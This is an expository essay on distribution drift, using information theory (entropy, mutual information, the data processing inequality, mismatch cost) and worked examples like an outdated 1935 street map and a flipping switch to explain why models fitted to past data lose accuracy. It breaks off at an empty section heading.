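# Distribution drift and the obsolescence of models fitted to the past

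## What it means for a model to fit a past world

A model fitted to data describes the world the data came from. If that world later changes, the model can still describe the past correctly but mislead people who rely on it now. Machine-learning researchers call this problem dataset shift or drift, and biologists study a version of it called evolutionary mismatch.

A street map is a simple example of a model that fits a past world. Suppose a surveyor accurately mapped every street of a town in 1935. Twenty years later the council cleared the centre, moved the bridge upstream and built a ring road. A visitor who follows the old map now arrives at a riverbank with no way across. The map fails only because the town has changed since it was drawn. Similarly, the human taste for sugar served people well while sweet food was scarce, but it is now out of date.

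Here, a model is any structure that was shaped by past data and that a person, organism or machine uses to predict or act. Fitting is the process that shapes it, whether training, selection or experience. A distribution is the pattern of what occurs in the data and how often. The ancestral distribution is the one the model was fitted to, and the present distribution is the one it is used on. Distribution drift is any change over time from the ancestral to the present distribution, slow or sudden. A model is faithful if it correctly describes its ancestral distribution, as the 1935 map does, whether or not it fits the present one.

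The definition is deliberately broad. It includes a power company's formula for electricity demand, because a statistician chose its coefficients to match past readings. It also includes a neural network, whose training adjusts many numerical weights until the errors on a set of examples become small. A commuter who leaves home at 7:40 because that has usually been early enough to catch the train has a habit fitted to a past timetable. Natural selection fits genomes to past conditions, since variants that left more descendants under those conditions became common. This is why the biologist Richard Dawkins could describe genes as a record of the worlds in which an animal's ancestors survived. Selection does not compare forecasts with outcomes, and a genome does not issue probabilities, so an observer who wants to score a genome as a forecaster must first translate a trait into the prediction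 it implies. All four nevertheless depend on past data in the same way, and all are vulnerable to change.

### Bits, surprise and mismatch

To ask how much a model is worth as a guide, one needs a unit. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies the bit. Adami (2016), in *What is information?*, defines information as whatever lets its holder predict with accuracy better than chance, and he separates it sharply from entropy, which measures how much somebody does not know. For a quantity X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

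H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because nobody learns anything from tossing it. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) uses the fair and two-headed coins to explain entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn the result of a toss, which is one for the fair coin and zero for the two-headed coin.

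Entropy depends on what the observer wants to know. Adami gives the example of a coin game in which the players also record which of four quadrants the face points to. The same coin then has eight outcomes and 3 bits of entropy. A thermometer sensitive enough to register how hard the coin landed would add more entropy. He therefore advises readers to trust differences between entropies, which he calls information. If a gambler discovers that a die never lands on six but lands on its other faces equally often, the entropy falls from log₂ 6 to log₂ 5 bits, and the gambler gains about 0.26 bits of information.

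When the knowledge about X comes from some other quantity Y, the difference has a name of its own, mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. If a friend looks at a fair coin and reports the result correctly nine times in ten, the report reduces the listener's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. The measure is symmetric, so the coin carries the same amount of information about the report, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

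Mutual information is an average and is never negative, but a single true message can leave an observer less certain than before. An example in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) can be restated with coins. In this version, the coin on the table has two heads nine times in ten and is otherwise fair. An observer who knows only this expects heads with a probability of 95%, which leaves 0.29 bits of entropy. Learning that the coin is fair raises the entropy to 1 bit, so the information gain is −0.71 bits. Averaged over both possible messages, the gain is still positive, at 0.19 bits.

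None of this yet scores a forecast against what happened. For that, statisticians use the log loss, the penalty

−log₂ q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that came about. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, introduces it through a football tournament in which the players submit probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Brazil wins an imaginary match against Ghana. A player who had given that result 55% pays 0.86 bits, one who had spread thirds over the three results pays 1.58, and one who had been certain of a draw pays an infinite amount. Some people count the infinite penalty as a defect. MacKay's answer is that in some circumstances it is accurate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result is out of the game.

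*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) reports that this penalty, the logarithmic rule, is the only one that both rewards forecasters for stating their true beliefs and depends solely on the probability they gave to what happened. The Brier score, a popular rival built from squared errors, also depends on the probabilities given to results that never occurred. Under it, a player who gave Brazil 50% comes out slightly ahead of the one who gave it 55%, merely because of how the two divided the remainder between those results.

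A forecaster who knows the true probabilities p still pays, on average, the entropy. Nobody can do better. A forecaster who uses other probabilities q pays more, and the average excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)/q(x).

This excess is the mismatch cost. Suppose a forecaster has watched a coin land heads nine times in ten and correctly forecasts a 90% chance of heads. If someone swaps in a fair coin and the forecast stays the same, the forecaster loses 0.15 bits on each head and 3.32 on each tail. The average is 1.74 bits a toss, of which 1 bit is unavoidable, so the mismatch cost is 0.74 bits. The reverse error is smaller. Forecasting 50% for the coin that favours heads has a mismatch cost of 0.53 bits a toss. Divergence therefore depends on which distribution is the truth and which is the forecast, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

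MacKay shows what such bits are worth in money. A bookmaker who believes a coin to be fair offers even odds on heads, and a bettor knows that heads has probability p. Her money grows fastest over many tosses if she stakes the fraction 2p − 1 of it on each toss, a rule known as Kelly betting. Her rate of growth then equals the bookmaker's mismatch cost. With p at 90%, she stakes four fifths of her money, and its logarithm rises by an average of 0.53 bits a toss, which corresponds to multiplying the money by about 1.44 each time.

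### Why an accurate model needs contact with the world

The formulas don't explain how a model comes to share information with the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, uses physics to argue in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* that this requires observation. He starts from Liouville's theorem. As a closed system develops, the volume of its possible states stays constant, so no process can turn several different starting states into the same end state. If uncertainty about one part of the system shrinks, it has to grow somewhere else, unless the parts were already correlated.

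In Yudkowsky's example, an observer M and an object Y each have four equally likely states, and so 2 bits of entropy each. If M's state always matches Y's, only four combinations can occur instead of sixteen, and the pair has 2 bits of entropy rather than 4. The missing 2 bits are the mutual information. M can then bring Y into state 1 from any state, because it can treat each case differently, and the four starting combinations still lead to four distinct end combinations. Such an M is a Maxwell's demon, the imaginary gatekeeper who makes a gas hot on one side and cold on the other by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. If M could get its 2 bits without ever interacting with Y, anyone could build such a demon and turn warm water into ice cubes and electric current without increasing entropy elsewhere, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that,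 to form accurate beliefs about a thing, "you really do have to observe it". *Beliefs Require Observations* (Nesov, Yudkowsky and PeerInfinity) puts this more briefly, describing knowledge as a correlation of belief with reality, which is mutual information.

The argument rules out being accurate on average without any contact with the facts, though a blind guess can still be right once. "Observe" has to include indirect contact, since a reader can learn a town's layout from someone else's photographs. Yudkowsky mentions the view that the energy is needed to erase old records and make room for new ones, rather than to observe, but he considers this a difference of wording. He also sets aside logical truths, which a reasoner can work out without observing anything. Neither point affects how the argument applies to outdated models.

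One detail of the example does bear on them, although Yudkowsky draws no conclusion from it. When M pushes Y into state 1, M's own state does not change. M is still a perfect record of Y's earlier state, with 2 bits of information about it, but it has no information about Y's current state. This does no harm in the toy case, because Y has only one possible state left and there is nothing more to know, whereas a visitor to a rebuilt town still has a lot to learn.

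John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, focuses on the process that makes the map. *The Missing Math of Map-Making* takes up Yudkowsky's story of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the page with signs that favour box B. The diamond's location had no causal influence on the conclusion, so skilful argument cannot make the conclusion more accurate. Wentworth asks more generally which causal processes do produce accurate maps, and he finds it odd that no mathematical theory answers this. Causality has a formalism, and information theory can measure how far a map corresponds to its territory, but he sees no account of summaries. If Google makes a street map of New York from photographs, for example, it discards nearly everything in them, and a theory would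 need to explain in what sense the resulting map is accurate.

Readers who replied to Wentworth offered partial answers. One compared the street map with a topographical map, which omits almost everything about the land but correctly shows which points are higher than others. Another argued that only the intent to summarise and the accuracy of the predictions mattered, and doubted that the causal history added anything. Wentworth conceded most of this, but he still wanted one theory to cover both, and he defended the causal history by arguing that it determines how accurate the predictions will be. A third reader pointed out that an advertising executive might care more about billboards than streets and would judge the same map differently, which is the same point Adami makes with the coin and its quadrants.

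Wentworth's defence helps explain how a map goes out of date. Unlike the arguer's chain, which was broken from the start, the chain of causes from the town to the surveyor's map is intact. Light reflected off the streets, and the surveyor measured them and drew what he measured. But the chain begins in the town of 1935, so the map can't show anything the council changed afterwards. Whether the map is out of date also depends on the question, since it is useless for finding the bridge but as good as ever for finding the hill.

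### One map, one town and the ensemble behind them

Strictly speaking, mutual information is a property of frequencies across many pairs of maps and towns, not of one map and one town, although it is natural to speak of "the information in this map". For example, a clock stopped at ten past four is right at that moment, but over the whole day its hands have zero mutual information with the time because they never move.

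To measure the information in the surveyor's map in bits, we have to imagine an ensemble of towns that might have existed, each with the map that the same methods would have produced. If the bridge was equally likely to be at any of four sites and the survey always records the right one, the map carries 2 bits about the bridge's location. If the survey copied the site from a template, the map carries no information about the location, even in the town where the template happens to be right. "This model's information" is therefore shorthand for the average information that this way of making models yields over the worlds in which it might have been used. To measure information about the present, the ensemble must also include the ways each town might have changed since its survey, so the number of bits assigned to the same map depends on the assumptions about those changes.

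Grünwald and Vitányi trace the limitation to Shannon's purpose. He was designing channels that had to cope with any message from a known source, so he was concerned with the source's statistics rather than the individual message. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought this approach suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubted that it suited a novel. His alternative measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The information that a map gives about a town is then the number of bits by which the map shortens the program for the town. This quantity is defined for one map and one town, without an ensemble, and Grünwald and Vitányi prove that its average agrees with Shannon's mutual information up to a term that depends on the complexity of the distribution. The information in a single model is therefore a meaningful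 quantity, but it is seldom practical to use because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program.

The choice of ensemble also determines which of two things we mean by a model's information. Across an ensemble of possible worlds, in which spammers write differently and training produces different filters, a spam filter's weights carry information about what spam looked like in the year of training. This may amount to thousands of bits. If we instead hold the world and the filter fixed and vary the messages, the filter's verdict carries information about whether a particular message is spam. It can carry at most 1 bit, because a question with two answers has at most 1 bit of entropy. If half of all messages are spam and the verdict is right 90% of the time for both spam and legitimate messages, it carries 0.53 bits, the same as the friend's report on the coin.

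A spam filter's verdicts are good because the filter has information about the state of the world, but some of that information can become outdated without making the verdicts worse. If spammers change their typefaces, for example, a filter whose verdicts never depended on typefaces sorts messages as well as before.

Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could learn from a model's verdict, which may differ from what a user gains by believing it. A filter that mislabels every message still provides a full bit of information, because anyone who knew of the fault could reverse the labels, but a user who trusts the labels is wrong every time. Log loss scores the forecast as given, so it penalizes these errors.

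The other caution is to compare a model with a current baseline. MacKay notes that forecasters usually measure themselves against a rival who knows only how often each result occurs. For a model in use, the equivalent is the base-rate forecast, which uses only the present overall frequencies. The frequencies must be current because those from an old table are themselves an outdated model.

### Bad fits, biased samples and changed worlds

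A map can be wrong for reasons unrelated to its age. If the surveyor was careless or had too little time to measure properly, the map never matched the land, even when it was new. The same goes for a clever arguer's page, written to support a conclusion chosen in advance, and for a formula fitted to so few readings that its coefficients mostly reflect chance.

Data may be collected carefully but only from the part of a population that is easy to reach, then treated as representative of the whole. Statisticians call this sample selection bias. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of systems that read medical scans, describes how patients whose images are cheap to obtain fill the training data, while those whose images are costly or difficult to obtain appear rarely or not at all. A model trained on such data may fit its sample perfectly, but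 even on the day the sample was collected, it did not represent the population on which doctors would use the model.

In the remaining case, the model was fitted correctly to a proper sample of a world that has since changed, like the map of 1935. The same survey notes that training data that match the conditions of use at first may still drift away from them later. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and that fail once the climate changes and renewable sources enter the supply. The historical readings were accurate, and the relation the models learned from them held at the time.

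In principle, an analyst can distinguish these failures by testing the model on fresh data from the same source and date as its training data, on a fair sample of the whole population from that date, and on current data. A badly fitted model fails the first test. A model trained on a biased sample passes the first but fails the second. An outdated model passes the first two and fails only the third. In practice, a fair sample from the past often no longer exists, and one model can have all three faults, so an engineer who sees only today's errors cannot determine their cause.

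Both surveys list biased sampling and changing environments as causes of one phenomenon, a mismatch between training data and data in use. That grouping makes sense for an engineer who has to repair the system. Distribution drift, as defined above, covers only the second cause, in which the fitting was sound and the world changed afterwards. The two causes differ in whether anyone could have avoided the mismatch when the data were collected. A more diligent surveyor could have walked the neglected districts in 1935, but not the ring road, because it did not exist yet. This difference remains even if one treats the 1935 data as a biased sample that leaves out every later year.

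## How a model's information about the present shrinks

An outdated model has no direct link with the present world. The old world shaped the model, and the old world also developed into the present one. The town of 1935 determined what the surveyor drew, and the same town, after twenty years of building, became the one a visitor walks through with his map. If M stands for the model, W₀ for the world it was fitted to and Wₜ for the world t steps later, the three form a chain:

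M — W₀ — Wₜ

W₀, the state of the old town in 1935, is the only link between the map and the rebuilt town. Someone who already knew every detail of the old town would learn nothing more about the rebuilt one from the map. This holds as long as nobody has corrected the map since 1935 and the map did not influence the rebuilding. W₀ also has to include any plans the surveyor saw. If the council showed him the route of a future ring road and he drew it on the map, the plans for that road already existed in 1935 and are part of W₀.

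### The data processing inequality

For any chain of this kind, a theorem called the data processing inequality limits what the model can reveal about the present:

I(M;Wₜ) ≤ I(M;W₀) and I(M;Wₜ) ≤ I(W₀;Wₜ).

A model can't contain more information about the present than it contains about the old world it was fitted to, or than that old world contains about the present. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, use both limits to ask how much living organisms can reveal about their ancestors. Because mutual information is symmetric, the same limits apply when the past is the evidence and the present is the unknown.

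The proof is short. Consider the information that M has about the old and the present world together. Counting the old world first gives I(M;W₀), and the present world adds nothing to that, because M is connected to it only through W₀. Counting the present world first gives I(M;Wₜ) plus I(M;W₀|Wₜ), which is what M would still teach about the old world to someone who knew the present one completely. The two totals must agree, so

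I(M;Wₜ) = I(M;W₀) − I(M;W₀|Wₜ).

The subtracted term is never negative, so I(M;Wₜ) cannot exceed I(M;W₀). This term measures what the user has lost, which is the part of the map describing streets that have left no trace in the present town. Exchanging M and Wₜ in the argument proves the other limit.

The surveyor's bridge shows how low the limit can be. An accurate survey gives 2 bits about which of four possible sites the bridge occupied in 1935. Suppose that in half of all such towns the council leaves the bridge alone, and in the other half it moves it to one of the three other sites at random. Then I(W₀;Wₜ) is 0.21 bits, so even a perfect map of the old town gives at most 0.21 bits about where the bridge stands now, although the map is still right half the time.

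Further work on old data therefore cannot restore the information that drift has removed. A better draughtsman might get more from the photographs of 1935, and a better statistician might refit the formula for electricity demand to the same readings. Both would raise I(M;W₀), but neither can change I(W₀;Wₜ). *Quantum information theory* likewise states that information lost to noise cannot be recovered by later processing of the noisy version.

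*When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026) describes a parallel effect in training models to generate networks whose links change over time. A model's loss on a later period splits exactly into the entropy of that period, which no model can avoid, and a divergence that depends on the model. As the model approaches a perfect fit to the earlier period, the divergence converges to a positive value, the mismatch cost, which is determined by how much the two periods differ.

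The inequality, however, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that processing data can create usable information for observers with limited computing power, because it brings out structure they could not have extracted from the raw data. A planner may therefore learn a good deal from a new analysis of the 1935 survey, but only information that the survey already contained.

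M itself stays the same throughout. Faded ink or a failed disk would reduce what M records about the old town, and making copies can prevent that loss. Copies don't help against drift, because the town itself has changed.

A large change need not destroy any information either. *Quantum information theory* adds that processing preserves all the information exactly when one can reconstruct the original from the result. If the council adds 100 to every house number, every address in an old directory is wrong. The directory, like the spam filter that mislabels every message, is still as informative as before to a reader who knows the rule, but not to one who takes its entries literally.

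### A world that flips

The simplest world with drift has two states, on and off, which are equally likely at the start. At each step the state flips with probability p = 0.05, whatever happened before. The model is a perfect copy of the first state, and nobody updates it.

After t steps the copy is wrong if the number of flips was odd. Sun and Cyr (2018), in *Sampling for Data Freshness Optimization*, who study how quickly sensor readings go stale, give the exact result. The probability that the copy is wrong is

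e = (1 − (1 − 2p)ᵗ) / 2,

and the information left in it is 1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

| Step | Chance that the copy is right | Information about the present (bits) | Upper limit, 0.81ᵗ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 56% | 0.01 | 0.015 |

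The copy's information about the current state falls much faster than its success rate suggests. At step 10 the copy is still right two times in three, but a random guess would be right half the time, and less than a tenth of a bit remains. By step 20 the switch has flipped only once on average, yet the copy has almost no information about the current state, though it still has its full bit about the first state.

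The last column comes from a sharper version of the theorem. The ordinary inequality shows only that the information cannot rise, so the decline could be too slow to notice. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results showing that a noisy step often multiplies the information by at most a fixed contraction factor below 1. For a two-state world the factor is (1 − 2p)², which is 0.81 when p is 0.05, so each step destroys at least 19% of the remaining information. The early steps destroy more, 29% in the first and 23% in the second. The loss per step then approaches 19%, at which rate the information halves about every 3.3 steps. With p at 0.01 the factor is 0.96 and halving takes about 17 steps, while with p at 0.5 a single step removes all the information.

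*Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (Attard, 2026) gives three conditions that a constant rate of loss requires. Each stage must depend only on the one just before it, every stage must have a contraction factor below 1, and no factor may exceed some fixed number below 1. The last two conditions can fail in practice. A town where nobody builds for ten years has a factor of 1 in each of those years. If changes keep becoming rarer, the factors can approach 1 so quickly that some of the information survives indefinitely.

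The flipping switch is typical of a wide class of worlds. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prove that in any world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, the information eventually decays exponentially, provided that the world can get from every state to every other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The decay factor per step is the square of the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of probabilities. For the switch, this eigenvalue is 1 − 2p, or 0.9, so the factor is again 0.81. A world that can get stuck is an exception. Sober and Steel point out that if one variant takes over a population and no mutation ever reintroduces its rival, the outcome remains evidence about the original proportions however much time passes.

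### Random walks and sudden breaks

A random walk loses information more slowly. In such a world a quantity moves up or down by a random amount at each step, and nothing pulls it back to a usual level. Suppose its starting value varies between possible worlds with variance V, each step adds independent noise with variance s², and both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. A perfect record of the starting value then has

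I = ½ log₂(1 + V / (t s²))

bits of information about the value after t steps. With V = 100 and s = 1, this gives 1.73 bits at step 10, 0.50 at step 100 and 0.07 at step 1,000. At step 100 a forecaster without the record faces a standard deviation of 14.1, and the record reduces it to 10. At step 1,000 it reduces 33.2 only to 31.6.

Once the accumulated noise is much larger than V, the information falls in proportion to 1/t, so a record ten times as old has about a tenth of the information. No constant contraction factor describes this decline, because the noise added at each step stays the same size while the total spread grows, so each step makes less difference than the one before. Polyanskiy and Wu mention Gaussian noise as a basic case in which information still shrinks but no fixed factor below 1 applies. Lin and Tegmark's theorem doesn't cover the random walk either, because its values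 are unbounded.

When a quantity tends to return to its usual level, information about its present value is again lost exponentially. Sun and Cyr treat a quantity that keeps a fraction a of its value at each step and receives fresh Gaussian noise, roughly as the temperature of a heated room drifts around the thermostat's setting. A perfect reading t steps old gives −½ log₂(1 − a²ᵗ) bits of information about the present value. With a at 0.9, that is 1.20 bits after one step and 0.09 after ten. After a hundred steps it is less than a billionth of a bit, whereas the record of the random walk still had half a bit. The loss matters little for the room, because its usual temperature is by then as good a guide as any reading that old could be.

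A sudden change of regime can remove all of a model's information about the present. If a railway replaces its timetable with one drawn up independently of the old one, I(W₀;Wₜ) drops to zero on the day of the change, and a habit fitted to the old timetable contains no information about the new one.

Averages can hide such breaks. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability at each step that somebody tosses a fair coin and sets the switch according to the result. Half of these tosses leave the switch as it was, so it flips with a probability of 0.05, and the process is identical to the flipping world above. In any single history, however, the old copy is fully reliable until the first toss and carries no information about the switch afterwards. The table shows a smooth decline only because the reader doesn't know when the first toss happened. There is a 35% chance that nobody has tossed the coin by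 step 10. A reader who knew whether a toss had happened, but not its result, would therefore get an average of 0.35 bits from the copy at that step, compared with 0.09 for a reader who didn't know.

Repeated breaks also make data pooled across them less informative. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) follows an artificial data stream through 25 abrupt changes in the rule that links an input to its label. Within each period the input remains highly informative about the label, but over the whole stream the mutual information between them falls towards zero, because the same input has had different labels under different rules. The paper argues that this happens whenever each new rule differs from all earlier ones, but that follows only if the rules are unrelated. If they agreed about most inputs, the pooled data would preserve what they had in common.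 A model that also receives the date as an input can separate the periods again.

Most worlds mix these kinds of change, and their parts change at different speeds. Sun and Cyr note that a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 15 metres in half a second, so a reading of its position is soon too old to steer by, while a reading of its engine temperature is still useful after several minutes. A model therefore loses information about some parts faster than others. If a model records ten independent switches, five that flip with a probability of 0.05 at each step and five with a probability of 0.001, it starts with 10 bits of information. After 20 steps it has 4.4 bits left, of which only 0.05 are about the five fast switches.

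A rapid loss followed by a long tail also appears in measurements. *Deterministic Chaos in Tropical Atmospheric Dynamics* reports that the mutual information between weather variables and their own earlier values dropped to about 10% after one day and then declined slowly. The paper attributes the slow decline to some persistent features of the weather. Lin and Tegmark measured how much information one symbol gives about a later one in a human chromosome, a Bach partita, and English and French texts. In all of them, it fell roughly as a power of the distance between the symbols, far more slowly than in any practical finite-state Markov chain. They show that layered rules, such as a grammar that expands phrases into smaller phrases, can produce this pattern. However, some of the longest-range dependence came from uninteresting sources, such as markup in the Wikipedia sample.

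### When old information becomes useful again

Information about a variable can vanish and come back. Suppose a night guard works two nights on and two nights off. A visitor notes that the guard is on duty but doesn't know whether it is his first night or his second. The guard is equally likely to be on or off the next night, but he is certain to be off the night after that. Starting with the night of the visit, the note gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1 bits of information about whether he is on duty each night.

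This increase is consistent with the data processing inequality, under which information cannot increase along a Markov chain. Whether the guard is on duty each night does not form such a chain, because knowing that he is on duty tonight does not make last night's record redundant. The two together reveal which night of his shift it is. His position in the four-night rota does form a Markov chain. The visitor's note always rules out two of the four positions, so it provides exactly 1 bit about his position every night. On some nights that bit determines whether he is on duty, and on others it doesn't.

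Shisher and Sun (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Aging*, analyse a noisier case. Each value in their series equals 0.1 times the previous value plus 0.8 times the value four steps back, plus random noise. Without the small measurement error they also include, their formulas imply that a single reading gives 0.07 bits about the value one step later, 0.02 bits two steps later, 0.05 bits three steps later and 0.83 bits four steps later, so the oldest reading is by far the most useful. If the observer receives four consecutive readings instead of one, older data are never better than newer data. Four readings contain everything in the past that affects the next value, so the sequence of these four-reading observations is a Markov chain. For shorter observations, Shisher and Sun measure the departure from a Markov chain by how much information an older reading adds when a newer one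 is known. If it adds little, information declines almost monotonically with age.

The same thing happens with data from real systems. *How Does Data Freshness Affect Real-time Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports that when a model received 1, 6 or 12 hours of weather readings, its error did not rise steadily with the age of the readings. With 24 hours of readings, the rise was nearly steady, presumably because a full day covers the daily cycle. The paper also gives an example without cycles. If an output depends on the input d steps earlier, that earlier input predicts the output better than the current input does.

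The effect is large enough to exploit. *Timely Communications for Remote Inference* (2024) lets a sensor choose which stored reading to transmit, and finds errors up to three times smaller than under the best schedule that sends only fresh readings. An engineer who discards a seasonal model in autumn may therefore want it back the next summer. An old model becomes useful again only if the conditions it was fitted to return, just as the 1935 map would become accurate again only if the council rebuilt the old bridge.

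### How much of the past bears on the future

So far the model's record was useful when it was made. Most of what an observer records never becomes useful for prediction at all, even in a world whose rules stay fixed. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of data. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, a past of length T and a future of length T′ share

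S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

bits. The entropy of a long stretch grows in proportion to its length, at some rate S₀. In the formula these proportional parts cancel, since S₀T + S₀T′ equals S₀(T + T′). The remainder has to grow more slowly than T. As the record gets longer, the predictive information becomes a vanishing fraction of all the information in it.

A complete record of 1,000 steps of the flipping switch has about 287 bits of entropy. Only the last entry helps predict the next step, and it gives 0.71 bits of information about that step, however long the record is. The record's predictive information is therefore about 0.25% of its entropy.

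The predictive information in a series of observations can keep growing even as its share of the total information approaches zero. When the observer is learning a rule with K unknown parameters from N observations, Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information grows roughly as (K/2) log₂ N. For a coin of unknown bias, that is about 5 bits after 1,000 tosses and 10 after a million. Predictive information grows faster for more complex sources. *Predictive Information*, by Bialek and Tishby, cites analyses of written texts in which it grows roughly as the square root of the length.

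The theorem assumes that the stream's statistics do not change over time, a property physicists call stationarity. It also assumes that the stream keeps producing surprises. The guard's rota produces none after the first few nights, so a long record of his duties has just 2 bits of entropy, all of them predictive.

When the rules themselves drift, a model loses more of its information about the present than the theorem implies. One of the paper's simulations is a row of a billion magnets, each pointing up or down, in which a number called the coupling sets how strongly neighbours tend to align. The program drew a new coupling at random every 400,000 magnets. An observer moving along the row can learn the current coupling more and more precisely, which helps predict the next magnet. That knowledge becomes useless at the next reset, because the new coupling is independent of the old one.

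When little of a long past is predictive, a forecaster should be able to ignore most of it. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this. If the past and the future share at most I bits of information, the best forecast from the last ℓ observations differs from the forecast of someone who knows the entire past by at most I/ℓ bits on average. For a process driven by 1,024 hidden states, I is at most 10 bits, so with 100 recent observations the average difference is at most 0.1 bits.

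The result assumes that the forecaster already knows how recent observations relate to the next one, though it doesn't require stationarity. The data needed to learn that relation can grow exponentially with ℓ, and much of it may have to come from the distant past. The guarantee also holds only on average. Sharan and colleagues warn that a forecaster can do well on average and still miss the rare occasions when the outcome depends on something from long ago, as it may in a story.

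### The energy cost of useless memory

For some physical systems, retaining information that doesn't help with prediction has a price in energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a system such as a molecule whose surroundings push it around. The surroundings supply a changing signal, and the system's state at each moment reflects the signal to some extent. Its memory is the mutual information between its state and the current signal, and its predictive power is the mutual information between the same state and the next value of the signal. The difference, which the paper calls "useless nostalgia", is exactly proportional to the energy that the system wastes on average when the signal changes:

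wasted energy = kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power),

with both quantities in bits, where T is now the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Added up over time, the nostalgia sets a lower limit on the total waste, because the system may waste more energy as it settles after each change.

If the signal is the flipping switch and the system holds a perfect copy of the switch's current state, the memory is 1 bit and the predictive power is 0.71 bits. Keeping the remaining 0.29 bits takes about 0.005 electronvolts of energy per step at room temperature. A molecule of ATP, the fuel for much of the machinery in cells, releases about 0.5 electronvolts. Using 0.005 electronvolts per step makes little difference to a person or a computer, but it may matter to a molecular motor that runs on single molecules of fuel.

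In the derivation, the signal can follow any random process, but the system must stay in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature and start in equilibrium with them. Its next state may depend only on its present state and the current signal, and it must not influence the signal. Its energy must also depend on the signal, so that a change in the signal does work on the system. The theorem therefore does not apply to a 1935 map in a drawer, because moving a bridge does no work on the paper.

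## Why an outdated model can be worse than none

Someone who uses an outdated model can do worse than someone with no model, because he acts on what he believes it shows. This can happen even though the information in an old copy of the flipping switch shrinks towards zero and never becomes negative.

### The gain over a base-rate forecast

Let X be the present state of the world and M the model's verdict on it. A base-rate forecaster ignores M and pays an average log loss of H(X). An ideal reader, who knows how often each state now accompanies each verdict, pays only H(X|M). The actual user gives state x the probability q(x|m) when the verdict is m. He pays H(X|M) plus the mismatch cost, which is the divergence of his q(x|m) from the true p(x|m), averaged over the verdicts. Subtracting his loss from the base-rate forecaster's gives

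gain = H(X) − H(X|M) − mismatch cost = I(X;M) − mismatch cost.

The mutual information is never negative, but the loss from mismatch can exceed it because that loss has no upper limit. Whenever it does, the outdated model is worse than none.

Suppose that in the flipping world, where the switch changes with probability 0.05 at each step, the user stays 99% sure of his copy however old it gets.

| Step | Information (bits) | Mismatch cost (bits) | Gain over ignorance (bits) |
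|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | +0.99 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.06 | +0.65 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.34 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.49 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.26 | −1.17 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.94 | −1.93 |

At step 4 the copy is right 83% of the time. The user loses 0.01 bits when it is right and 6.64 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 1.15 bits. A base-rate forecaster, who always says 50%, loses 1 bit every time, so the user does worse than he would without the copy, even though it still carries 0.34 bits of information about the switch. By step 20 almost none of that information is left, but the user's average loss keeps rising. In the long run he loses 2.33 bits more per forecast than someone who never saw the copy.

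The damage comes from his confidence. Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, derive a formula that covers this case. If a signal about two equally likely states is right with probability p, and the user believes that it is right with probability x, then

gain = 1 + p log₂ x + (1 − p) log₂(1 − x).

At step 4 this is positive for every x between 50% and about 98%. A user who is 90% sure gains 0.30 bits, and one who is 60% sure gains 0.16. Too much confidence can lose more bits than the model ever provided, while too little only wastes some of the information, because a forecast between the current base rate and the true probability never does worse than the base rate.

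If the relation reverses completely, the switch is always in the opposite state to the copy. The copy still carries a full bit of information about the switch, as does the spam filter that mislabels every message about whether that message is spam. But a user who is 99% sure that the copy matches the switch loses 6.64 bits every time, 5.64 more than if he ignored the copy and assigned even odds. Even at 60% confidence he would lose 1.32 bits, still more than with even odds. Ecological traps are a biological example, in which animals prefer the habitats that are now worst for them.

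To get the full 0.34 bits at step 4, the user needs to know how old the copy is and how often the switch flips, but not whether it has flipped. In the reversed world, he needs to know that the relation has reversed. If he considers reversal and no reversal equally likely, his best forecast is 50% and the copy is useless to him. He can therefore use the information in an outdated model only if he knows how the world has changed, or at least how it usually changes.

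### Ruin and extinction

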